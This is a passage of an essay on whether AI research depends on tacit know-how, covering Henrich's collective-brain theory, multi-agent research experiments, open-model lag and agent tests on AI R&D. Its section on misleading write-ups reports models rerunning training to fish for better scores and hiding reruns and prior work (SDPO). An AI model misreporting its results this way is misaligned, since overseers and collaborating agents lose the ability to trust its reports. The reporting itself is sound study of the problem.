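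The opposite prediction is that such a jump happens only once, because going from no cumulative culture to some was a far bigger change than going from some to slightly more. AI systems already learn from a vast body of human writing, so one that accumulated knowledge a little faster than people do would contribute to the human economy rather than outpace it. This seems right if the advantage is that small. But it might be larger, since people sleep, grow old, and specialize because nobody has time to learn everything, and AI systems might differ from them in all these respects at once.

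AI might not need a population. In the simulations, the drawbacks of a brain rose steeply with its size, so it was better to spread knowledge over many individuals. Computer memory doesn't become disproportionately expensive as it grows, and a program doesn't die of old age, so one large system might hold what thousands of people have to divide between them. It would still have to learn from people at first, because they have discovered most of what is known. Holding everything in one place would save only the effort of passing knowledge on, and the system would still have to test its new ideas.

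### Henrich on AI

In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Henrich that AI systems could copy everything they know, communicate faster than speech and multiply without limit. Patel said Henrich's theory therefore seems to predict that they will form an enormous collective brain. Henrich agreed that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain" but had no strong opinion about how far this would go.

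Patel also suggested that Henrich's work makes a single superintelligence less likely to be very powerful. Henrich agreed, which is consistent with the idea of the collective brain. The argument has the same weakness as Chollet's argument about people with high IQs, because human history has no example of a mind far more capable than everyone else's.

Patel argued that ants have farming, livestock and division of labour, but that no amount of collective learning would get them to the moon. Henrich answered that most human societies never got there either, and that the ones that did relied on standards of evidence that had evolved culturally. Patel replied that chimpanzees could not arrive at the scientific method through culture alone, and Henrich conceded that their genes would also have to change. Even on Henrich's view, individual ability limits what a group can accumulate.

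Henrich worried that a population of AI systems might be too uniform, and too sheltered from shocks, to come up with much that is new. Many human innovations began as copying mistakes that turned out to be improvements, and others came from chance meetings. For example, companies in Silicon Valley are more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and economic crises also force people to try new things. Patel imagined making a thousand exact copies of a successful company staffed by AI. Henrich warned that a company copied unchanged might no longer work ten years later, though keeping many different versions could solve this.

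Copying mistakes are probably the easiest source of variation to replace, because developers can add randomness whenever they like. Uniformity is harder to fix, because versions of the same model may keep producing similar ideas regardless of their instructions.

The internet's record is a reason not to expect too much from faster communication. Patel asked Henrich why the internet had not produced a great burst of innovation, and Henrich did not have a full answer. Direct flights between two cities still increase the flow of ideas between them, even though their residents can exchange messages for free. Henrich thinks people need to build trust before they share ideas, especially with those who differ most from them and therefore have the most to offer. Copies of one AI system may not need to build trust, but they also have less to teach each other because they are so similar.

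### Henrich's equation for copies of an AI system

Henrich's equation for the change in average skill, −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), can be used to compare these worries. In the equation, α is the difficulty of copying and β is the variation among the *N* learners. Henrich designed it for people, so the comparison below is an illustration, not a published finding.

Copying a file loses nothing, so the transmission loss is zero for any skill the file contains, and a single stored copy can preserve a craft that would otherwise have needed thousands of people. But exact copies don't vary, so β is also zero. The equation then gives no change for a group of any size, which means that even a billion identical copies that only copied each other would never forget anything or improve.

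Among people, imperfect copying causes both losses of skill and lucky improvements. With AI systems, developers can keep the original file, have copies try different things, and adopt only the changes that work, so a failed attempt wastes compute but doesn't destroy any skill. How much the copies gain as a group in each round depends on how many different things they try and how widely the results vary.

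A thousandfold rise in *N* adds only 6.9β (β × ln 1,000), and even this assumes that every member tries something different. Suppose a million copies of an AI system work on the same problem but try only 100 different approaches between them. The best approach should be about 4.6β better than average. A thousand people who each try something different, with equally varied results, should find one that is 6.9β better.

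Extra attempts are worth much less if results follow a normal curve instead of Henrich's Gumbel curve:

| Different approaches tried | Expected best result with a Gumbel curve | Expected best result with a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 | 4.9 |

The results are measured in standard deviations above the average attempt. Going from a thousand approaches to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations with a normal curve, compared with 5.4 with a Gumbel curve.

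The equation leaves out the length of a generation, and shorter generations may be AI systems' biggest advantage. People take decades to pass on a craft, while an AI system can pass on a result in seconds. A million copies could gain less per generation than a thousand people do and still move far ahead by completing many more generations. But they must first produce a result to share, and if that requires a week-long training run, they can complete only about 50 generations a year, however quickly they think.

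Copying is also lossless only within one generation of models. A new model often learns partly from text that an older one produced, which is more like a pupil learning from a teacher than copying a file. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites some evidence that repeatedly training models on their own output makes progress level off or even reverse. Zhong and colleagues connect this problem, called model collapse, to a loss of variety. Genewein and colleagues think developers may be able to avoid it by using extra compute to improve the older model's answers before the new model learns from them.

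### Cultural and cooperative improvement

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could improve itself and compare each to a kind of human evolution:

- Genetic improvement changes the system's code or the design of its hardware.
- Cultural improvement produces things that save effort later, such as software tools, proofs, notes and training data.
- Cooperative improvement divides work among specialists, which frees resources that the group can use to grow and specialize further.

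Culture and cooperation are easy to confuse because human societies usually develop them together. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity while farming or hunting for his food, even if he had every useful physics book. If larger islands in Oceania had more kinds of tools because people specialized, the advantage came from cooperation and did not depend on how well people copied each other.

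This classification also changes what Yudkowsky's Go example shows. Genewein and colleagues count AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also learned by playing itself, as a case of cultural improvement, because each version of the network trained on games that earlier versions produced. AlphaGo Zero learned the same way, building up a large body of skill step by step without human culture.

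Genewein and colleagues find that specialization is often superficial in today's groups of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Each agent is usually the same general-purpose model with different instructions, so the group tends to gain from working in parallel rather than from real differences in expertise. People specialize because learning a second profession takes years, but an agent that can already do every job on its team has much less to gain from dividing up the work. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more a group of near-identical agents can achieve together than separately.

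### Generations of AI learners

AI systems have accumulated skills over generations in small artificial worlds. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In one task, agents moved around a grid of 49 squares and had to discover the right order to visit several goals, while seeing only the squares just ahead of them. In other tasks, they had to work out a hidden sequence of digits or find a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see.

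Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation. It saw that agent throughout its first attempt, then less and less often, and not at all on its last. Chains of generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience.

Cook and colleagues had to stop the agents from relying too much on imitation. In one version of the experiment, the demonstrator made deliberate errors during training, so the agents learned that it could be wrong. Without enough exploration of its own, each generation would have been only as good as the last. This supports Henrich's concern about copying too faithfully, although the tasks were far simpler than research and the agents were not language models.

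Language models can also pass on inventions. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents developed new languages. Only sufficiently strong models could invent a language, but weaker models that joined later could learn some of them. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, people learned from machines a strategy that they almost never found alone. Both results suggest that a group needs more ability to make a discovery than to keep it. If so, discoveries by a few very capable AI systems might improve the performance of many weaker ones, but a large number of weak systems might never make those discoveries themselves.

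More capable models do not automatically develop a culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they could leave objects for others to use. The agents extended earlier creations and formed institutions, but only when environmental pressure, limits on their abilities and lasting shared objects were all present. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped accumulating culture. The need for environmental pressure fits Henrich's point about shocks. Still, research agents inside a company would get their goals and deadlines from people, so they may not need a harsh environment to keep working.

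### Teams of research agents

AI agents waste effort when they can't see each other's results. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) compares today's AI discovery systems to scientists before preprints and public datasets existed, because most runs start from scratch and their results seldom reach other agents. It introduces EinsteinArena, a platform where agents can discuss and build on each other's solutions to open problems, and where solutions are scored automatically.

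*AutoScientists* (2026) compared AI agents that shared results with agents that worked in isolation, all running experiments to improve the training of a language model. Within their first two experiments, five of the six isolated agents found the same first improvement, which was to halve the amount of data the model processes in each training step. The isolated group spent about a third of its budget on duplicate experiments. Its best model had an error score of 0.9833 (lower is better) after 50 different experiments. The full system, whose agents shared results and a list of dead ends, reached 0.9777 after 71. The isolated version also had fewer agents, so the lack of sharing may not explain the whole difference.

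The duplicates support the idea that copies of a model are not independent learners, since six people might have begun with six different ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study, "Artificial Hivemind", which found that ideas from language models cluster in a few narrow areas. The survey suggests that this clustering may be a lasting feature of current models and that adding more agents may not solve it.

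Sharing information doesn't ensure that AI agents explore widely. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked for several days on post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. Altogether, they looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available to them. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same one as their main source, and none ran a controlled comparison of it with another. That dataset made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture.

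The four agents later tried to diversify and failed. *Athanor* cites an Anthropic study that also found that agents with the same model, software and context act so similarly that one agent's decision becomes everyone's. The four agents did become good at combining their work. After a notice almost 16 hours into the project, they wrote 160 versions of their shared notes and began to reuse each other's partly trained models. By the fifth day, every new model included training from all four. They could preserve and merge results much more easily than people can, but they were all improving the same recipe.

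Small separate teams seem to share results without losing variety. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 copies of an AI agent 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer graded every attempt. The agents worked alone, in ten separate teams of ten, or, on four of the tasks, as one team of 100. Teammates could read and post notes in a shared forum.

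Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their best score was 27% higher on average. On the proof task, the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. Increasing a single team from 64 agents to 100 lowered its score on all four. Derex and Boyd's human players also did better when only partly connected, although the small agent teams exchanged nothing with each other.

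Wang and colleagues explain the results with a formula much like Henrich's. If scores follow a normal curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent attempts should score about *μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*). Lone agents provide the most attempts but have a low average, while one big team may have a high average but counts as only one attempt. On a machine-learning task, a lone agent scored 52 on average and a team of ten scored 79. The teams' lead was 2.3 of the lone agents' standard deviations, and they needed only 1.4 to make up for having a tenth as many attempts. The formula correctly predicted which method would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

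Teams whose members had no set roles did better than teams in which one agent assigned the work. This agrees with Genewein and colleagues' view that agent groups gain little from dividing up jobs. Sharing among agents mattered more than how they divided the work. On 8 of the 12 tasks, the average team of ten agents beat the best of ten agents working alone for the same amount of time.

The experiment also compared group work with individual ability. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and a team of ten cost about as much as one or two agents running on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol. On the proof task, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent beat the average Qwen team, but for the price of five such agents, eight Qwen teams scored slightly higher, 52 against 48. The Qwen teams won four of the eight tasks that had enough data for this comparison. Groups of weaker agents can therefore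 sometimes make up for a large difference in ability, though stronger agents could also work in teams. When Wang and colleagues tried a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teamwork added little on tasks that were easy for the model but still helped clearly on hard ones.

All these comparisons depend on an automatic scorer that can pick out the best attempt. Small experiments in AI research do this less reliably, as in the data filter example, and checking more of the winners at full scale takes more compute. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that automated researchers, however fast they run, will have to carry out larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

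## How much AI know-how is written down and how fast it spreads

The agents in those experiments began with a working program and an automatic scorer. A company that trains a large language model has to build both, and its staff learn a great deal that they never publish. Yet rivals usually match a leading model within about a year. Either such unpublished knowledge matters less in AI than it did in measuring sapphire, or it spreads much faster.

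### What a training paper leaves out

Most of the decisions that matter in training a model "never make it into the final paper", says Tunstall of Hugging Face in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*. The company, which hosts and builds open AI models, has published much of the missing detail in a long training guide, and Meta had earlier published its engineers' logbook.

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, between November 2021 and January 2022. The training logbook is 114 pages long. Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the training job was running for only 52% to 59% of that period.

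*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the main problems in about a page. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. Sometimes the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, shot up and stayed up. The engineers then went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and continued with a lower learning rate, much like the team in the invented data filter example. Choosing the checkpoint took some skill. The engineers had noticed that when the loss shot up, a scaling factor in the software tended to fall to zero and the signals in the model's last layer grew, so they looked for a checkpoint where the scaling factor was still healthy and the signals were about to shrink.

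*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) gives a less tidy account, based on a talk by Susan Zhang. Five engineers had three months, and they made about ten false starts in the first. They settled most questions by debate and had no formal process for running experiments. Many of the problems were hard to reproduce in smaller models, although a 66-billion-parameter version was even less stable than the full one. The team had also overlooked a safer number format, and an audience member said the one they used was known to cause instability.

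At the same workshop, a speaker from Google described a different remedy for a jump in the loss, which was to go back to an earlier point in training and skip the next few batches of data. Anyone who had read only one of the two teams' papers would have known only one of the remedies.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers SmolLM3, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which the company trained for about a month on 384 chips. The team first had to choose a data mixture, meaning the shares of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. A published study recommended 25% code, but scores on English tests fell when the team tried this, so it cut the share to 10%. Scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they seem like ideal training material. A model trained on Wikipedia gets a lower loss than one trained on web pages simply because Wikipedia is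 easier to predict, so the loss is not a reliable guide to choosing data.

The team ran more than 100 small experiments, and the full run still went wrong four times:

- Within hours, training slowed sharply. The full dataset was too big for the shared storage system, which kept moving files elsewhere and fetching them back. The team copied the data onto every machine and kept a loaded spare.
- Training still slowed down at intervals. The program that fed text to the model was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short experiments had not exposed the fault. The team replaced it with the program it had used for its previous model.
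- The loss then looked noisier than before. This reminded the team of a bug from years earlier, and it found that one long, low-quality file could now fill a whole batch of training data. Shuffling the data fixed this.
- After a trillion tokens (short pieces of text), SmolLM3 was scoring worse than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same stage, although SmolLM2 was little more than half the size. The loss curve looked fine. The team had split SmolLM3 across pairs of chips and had mistakenly given both chips the same random seed, so the starting values in the two parts were correlated. Correcting this took a few lines of code, but the team had to start the run again.

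All these fixes are easy to write down, and Hugging Face has now done so, which makes them codified knowledge. Three things that are harder to get from a paper helped the team find the fixes. It remembered an old bug, had kept SmolLM2's checkpoints for comparison, and knew which parts of the system it had never tested.

Hugging Face's accounts also allow a rough estimate of how much compute such knowledge saves. The main run took 276,480 chip-hours, and the experiments and repairs took another 161,280. A team that knew all the answers in advance could have trained the same model with 37% less compute, a compute multiplier of about 1.6. Know-how probably saves more at companies that experiment more. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research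 group that tracks AI progress.

Newcomers can now start from what others have tested. Alibaba based its first Qwen models on the design of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough compute could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3. Argonne National Laboratory's course (2026) for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model covers automatic restarts after the kind of failure that kept Meta's engineers busy in 2021. Much of the know-how that was scarce then is now in teaching material, though the leading companies have since moved on to problems that no course covers.

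### How far behind the followers are

If unwritten know-how were a high barrier, companies without it should stay years behind. Many of the companies that trail the leaders release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI measures the lag by combining many benchmarks into one index and working out how long ago the best closed model scored no higher than today's best open-weight one. It also uses the index to compare Chinese and American models, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for narrower skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute.

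| Comparison | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
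| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is probably too low, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if the closed model isn't clearly better. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

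Developers can also tune a model to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so such comparisons cannot include them.

Some reports describe a much smaller gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. A lead that small is compatible with a lag of several months, because a few percent on a test can take that long to gain. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months.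 Six to ten months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag for the best open-weight models.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but kept the details secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

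This was very fast compared with the 20 years that Western physicists needed to repeat the sapphire measurement. But DeepSeek was already experienced. It built R1 on top of DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in December and which, by Epoch AI's figures, accounts for about four-fifths of the compute that went into R1. The 130 days are therefore a measure of how quickly an expert team could add one new technique to a system it already knew how to build. Even that measure may be inexact, because DeepSeek could have begun similar work before September, and OpenAI must have had its method working for some time before it released anything.

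Matching o1 on tests was also easier than matching it in practical use. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the same programming tasks as the leading closed ones.

Companies that started later are a better test of what a newcomer needs. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that some Chinese companies began building general-purpose models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many got close to the best open models in just six months. When they started, they could already download DeepSeek's models and read its papers, which described much of its method.

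### How know-how travels

Papers mostly describe the methods that worked. Open code and downloadable models contain more of the know-how, because they include details the developers never thought to mention. A programmer can copy a tested setting without knowing why it matters, much as a visitor could copy the position of the TEA laser's capacitor, but the programmer doesn't have to travel.

Staff who change employer bring their judgement and their memory of what failed. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, but notes that people also move the other way. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so hiring probably helps the leaders at least as much as the followers.

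A company can also train its model on the outputs of a competitor's, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI thinks, on patchy evidence, that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several times over. Distillation passes on a model's abilities but not the know-how to produce them, much as the British laboratory that gave up on building a TEA laser and bought one got a laser without learning how to build it. Distilling a model into a much smaller one also loses a lot of its ability. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 33.8%.

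The last way know-how spreads is through independent rediscovery. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, when little about the method was public. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once someone had shown it was possible.

Whether a follower's fast progress supports the idea that tacit knowledge limits research depends on which of these routes it took. If knowledge passes mainly between people, a company that hires a leading company's staff should catch up quickly, as the Glasgow group did with Checkhov's help, so fast progress after hiring would support the idea. Fast progress after distillation would be little evidence either way, because the follower has copied the product. A short lag is evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge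 only if the followers had no such help and worked the method out from public information.

AlphaFold 2 comes closest to such a case. DeepSeek's R1 may be another, since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made it hard to train on. But outsiders don't know what DeepSeek's staff had heard from people at other companies, or how much text from other models was in R1's training data.

The lag also depends on compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI estimates that a follower would need perhaps three months for a new training run, even if it learned every secret on the day of a release. If the total lag is six to ten months, that leaves three to seven months for experiments and acquiring know-how. Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

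Compute is not enough by itself, though. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out within a month of each other in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI may have had different priorities, or it may have had better methods or data, which are largely matters of know-how.

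### An AI agent with the company archive

An AI agent inside a company could read all of the company's code, experiment logs and internal messages, which no employee has time to do. It would then have far more information than a published paper contains, including details of failed experiments.

An AI agent that could read a company's written records would learn most of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could explain but don't. With the old bug reports, an agent could have connected SmolLM3's noisy loss to the earlier fault even if everyone who remembered it had left. It would still miss whatever nobody typed. It could learn from Meta's logbook that the engineers lowered the learning rate, but if they settled the matter in conversation, the arguments for the alternatives may be lost. A company could preserve much of this missing information by recording its meetings.

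In AI research, the closest thing to somatic (bodily) knowledge is recognizing trouble in a loss curve at a glance. A model could probably learn this from thousands of stored curves with known outcomes, without anyone describing what to look for.

Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest case, but Collins's example, language, gives some reason for optimism. Nobody has spelled out all the rules of a language, yet language models learned to write fluently from examples. A company's past decisions about which results to trust might similarly teach a model the standards behind them. But a company has far fewer examples than the internet has sentences, and its standards may change as its models grow.

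SmolLM3 gives some idea of how much work an archive could save and how much would still take experiments. Someone could in principle have found the causes of all four faults before the launch by reading the code and checking the size of the storage, so a sufficiently careful agent might have prevented them by reasoning alone. But the repairs and the restart took only about 11% of the project's total compute, while the planned experiments took 26%. An agent could not have learned from the code or the logs that 10% was a better share of code than 25% unless somebody had already tested it on a similar model. Meta's engineers had the same difficulty with problems that hardly appeared at smaller scales.

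An archive that an AI agent can use is also easier to steal than know-how that people carry in their heads. Companies already guard some of this information closely. Anthropic, for example, had evidence redacted from a report by the evaluation group METR because it might help other developers. Until now, a competitor that obtained such records would also have needed people to interpret them, but with a capable agent it might need far fewer.

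## Tests of AI agents on AI research tasks

Researchers can find out how much an AI agent depends on unwritten know-how by giving it a research problem and seeing where it gets stuck. Earlier tests covered parts of a research project. In RE-Bench, agents and human experts worked on the same seven engineering problems. In PaperBench, agents tried to reproduce the results of published papers, and in ResearchGym, they tried to improve on older methods without seeing a published one. MLS-Bench, from Lyu and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can invent methods that work in many settings instead of applying existing ones. Two tests from 2026 covered a whole research project, which agents had to complete alone.

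### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes during the later stages of training. Epoch AI chose two models that had not been trained on the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one chip), a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

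On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and counted only changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no gain over the existing one.

These two runs can't show whether the agents lacked reasoning ability or know-how, because a shortage of either could stop someone from thinking of SDPO. A shortage of compute is a less likely explanation, because both agents used part of their allowance to repeat nearly identical runs, which suggests that they ran out of promising ideas before they ran out of compute. The allowance was small, though, at about 1% of what Hugging Face used for SmolLM3's main training run. Repeating the test with ten times the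 compute would show whether compute was the limit.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye tested two of these and also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain, adjusted for training time |
| Fable 5 | Nothing | No real gain |
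| GPT-6 Astra | Had probably memorized the paper | Better than the models that knew nothing, but short of SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Had probably memorized the paper | Short of SDPO, after giving up an attempt to implement it |
| Fable 5 | Had the text of the paper | Short of SDPO |

The runs in which the model had information about SDPO are more direct evidence on know-how. The model no longer had to come up with a new idea, so it was in roughly the same position as a British laboratory trying to build a TEA laser from published papers. It still had to work out what the paper left out, such as minor settings, the order in which to check things, and how to tell a bad idea from a bug. These models did not match SDPO, which suggests that published text and strong reasoning were not enough. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

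Fable 5.1's run especially seems to show a lack of know-how. The model started to implement SDPO, got several bad results and dropped it. Somebody who had made SDPO work would have suspected the implementation before the method, and might have known which setting to check. The Glasgow physicists similarly accepted disappointing measurements of sapphire until Checkhov showed them it was worth continuing.

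A good enough reasoner might have found the fault without help, though, so weak reasoning could also explain the failure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This may have lowered Fable's scores, but it can't explain why OpenAI's Astra also fell short. To isolate the effect of know-how, Epoch AI could give the same model the SDPO team's code and experiment logs, or let it ask the team questions, while keeping the compute the same. It would also help to test experienced engineers with only the paper and 3,000 GPU-hours, since they might fall short too.

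### Misleading write-ups

Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results by repeating training runs and reporting the best score. Scores vary slightly between identical runs, so the best of many will look like progress even if the method does nothing. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

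The write-ups also gave long explanations of mechanisms that did very little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Astra did not disclose that it had started from SDPO, although it had searched for that name in the code it was given. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

None of the three limits explains the misreporting well. The models had the relevant knowledge, since they had noted what the reruns would do, and more compute would have allowed more reruns. The misreporting matters because accumulating knowledge depends on accurate reports. In a shared record like the one in *AutoScientists*, a false success would lead other agents to pursue a useless method. People can prevent this by checking every result, but Owen and Bye point out that this removes much of the benefit of using AI for research.

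### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations, which, unlike InnovationEval, gave agents no score to improve. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

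One test used two papers. The first was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The second was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model, additional GPU credits, and full internet access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the table paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

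The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the eleven who answered expected them to. The agents resolved every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them.

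The original authors also thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents had trouble testing them. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. In the table project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly using artificially altered data. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work, and spent the rest of the week on a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

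A lack of compute doesn't seem to have caused these failures. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of data and experiments rather than their quantity. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on every stage from idea to finished paper, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for a larger test of the best one. A bigger budget might have helped Sol, but so would better planning.

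Weak reasoning explains part of the result. Concluding from six failures that nothing can work is a plain logical error. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 also produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing, although it failed in the same basic ways.

Other failures look more like missing know-how. Experienced researchers have a sense of how much evidence a conference expects and when to believe a negative result from a small test, which is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. But the agents had access to some of this knowledge, because Kirgis and colleagues had them send drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer was a separate copy of the agent's own model, and it never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, including hand-picked data and conclusions that went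 beyond the tests. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they gave serious objections about as much weight as trivial ones.

Opus 4.8 could therefore state what was wrong with a paper but could not use this to do better research. Polanyi's medical student similarly knows the list of symptoms but cannot apply it to a patient. Kirgis and colleagues describe a gap between producing research and judging it, but add that the model may be a worse judge than it seems. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

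Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or couldn't let go of an early conclusion. The design can't settle this because the original authors had more time and GPU-hours than the agents, as well as colleagues and years of experience. A better test of know-how would keep the model and budget the same and give the agents a record of the approaches the original authors had abandoned.

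Unlike the models in InnovationEval, these agents reported their results honestly and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because they had no single score to raise by repeating a run.

The evidence is thin because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI agent had done the work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improvement, which could influence how they run such tests. They expect rapid progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but doubt that this will lead to explosive growth. They also say it is unclear whether frontier progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. Several stronger models have come out since the experiments.

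### Tasks with a clear score

Agents do much better when a program can immediately measure whether a change has helped. The CIFAR-10 speedrun is a competition to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on one chip as fast as possible. In a test with five runs per model and 100 million tokens per run, Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, a 7.6% improvement. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat the 1.98-second record with the same budget.

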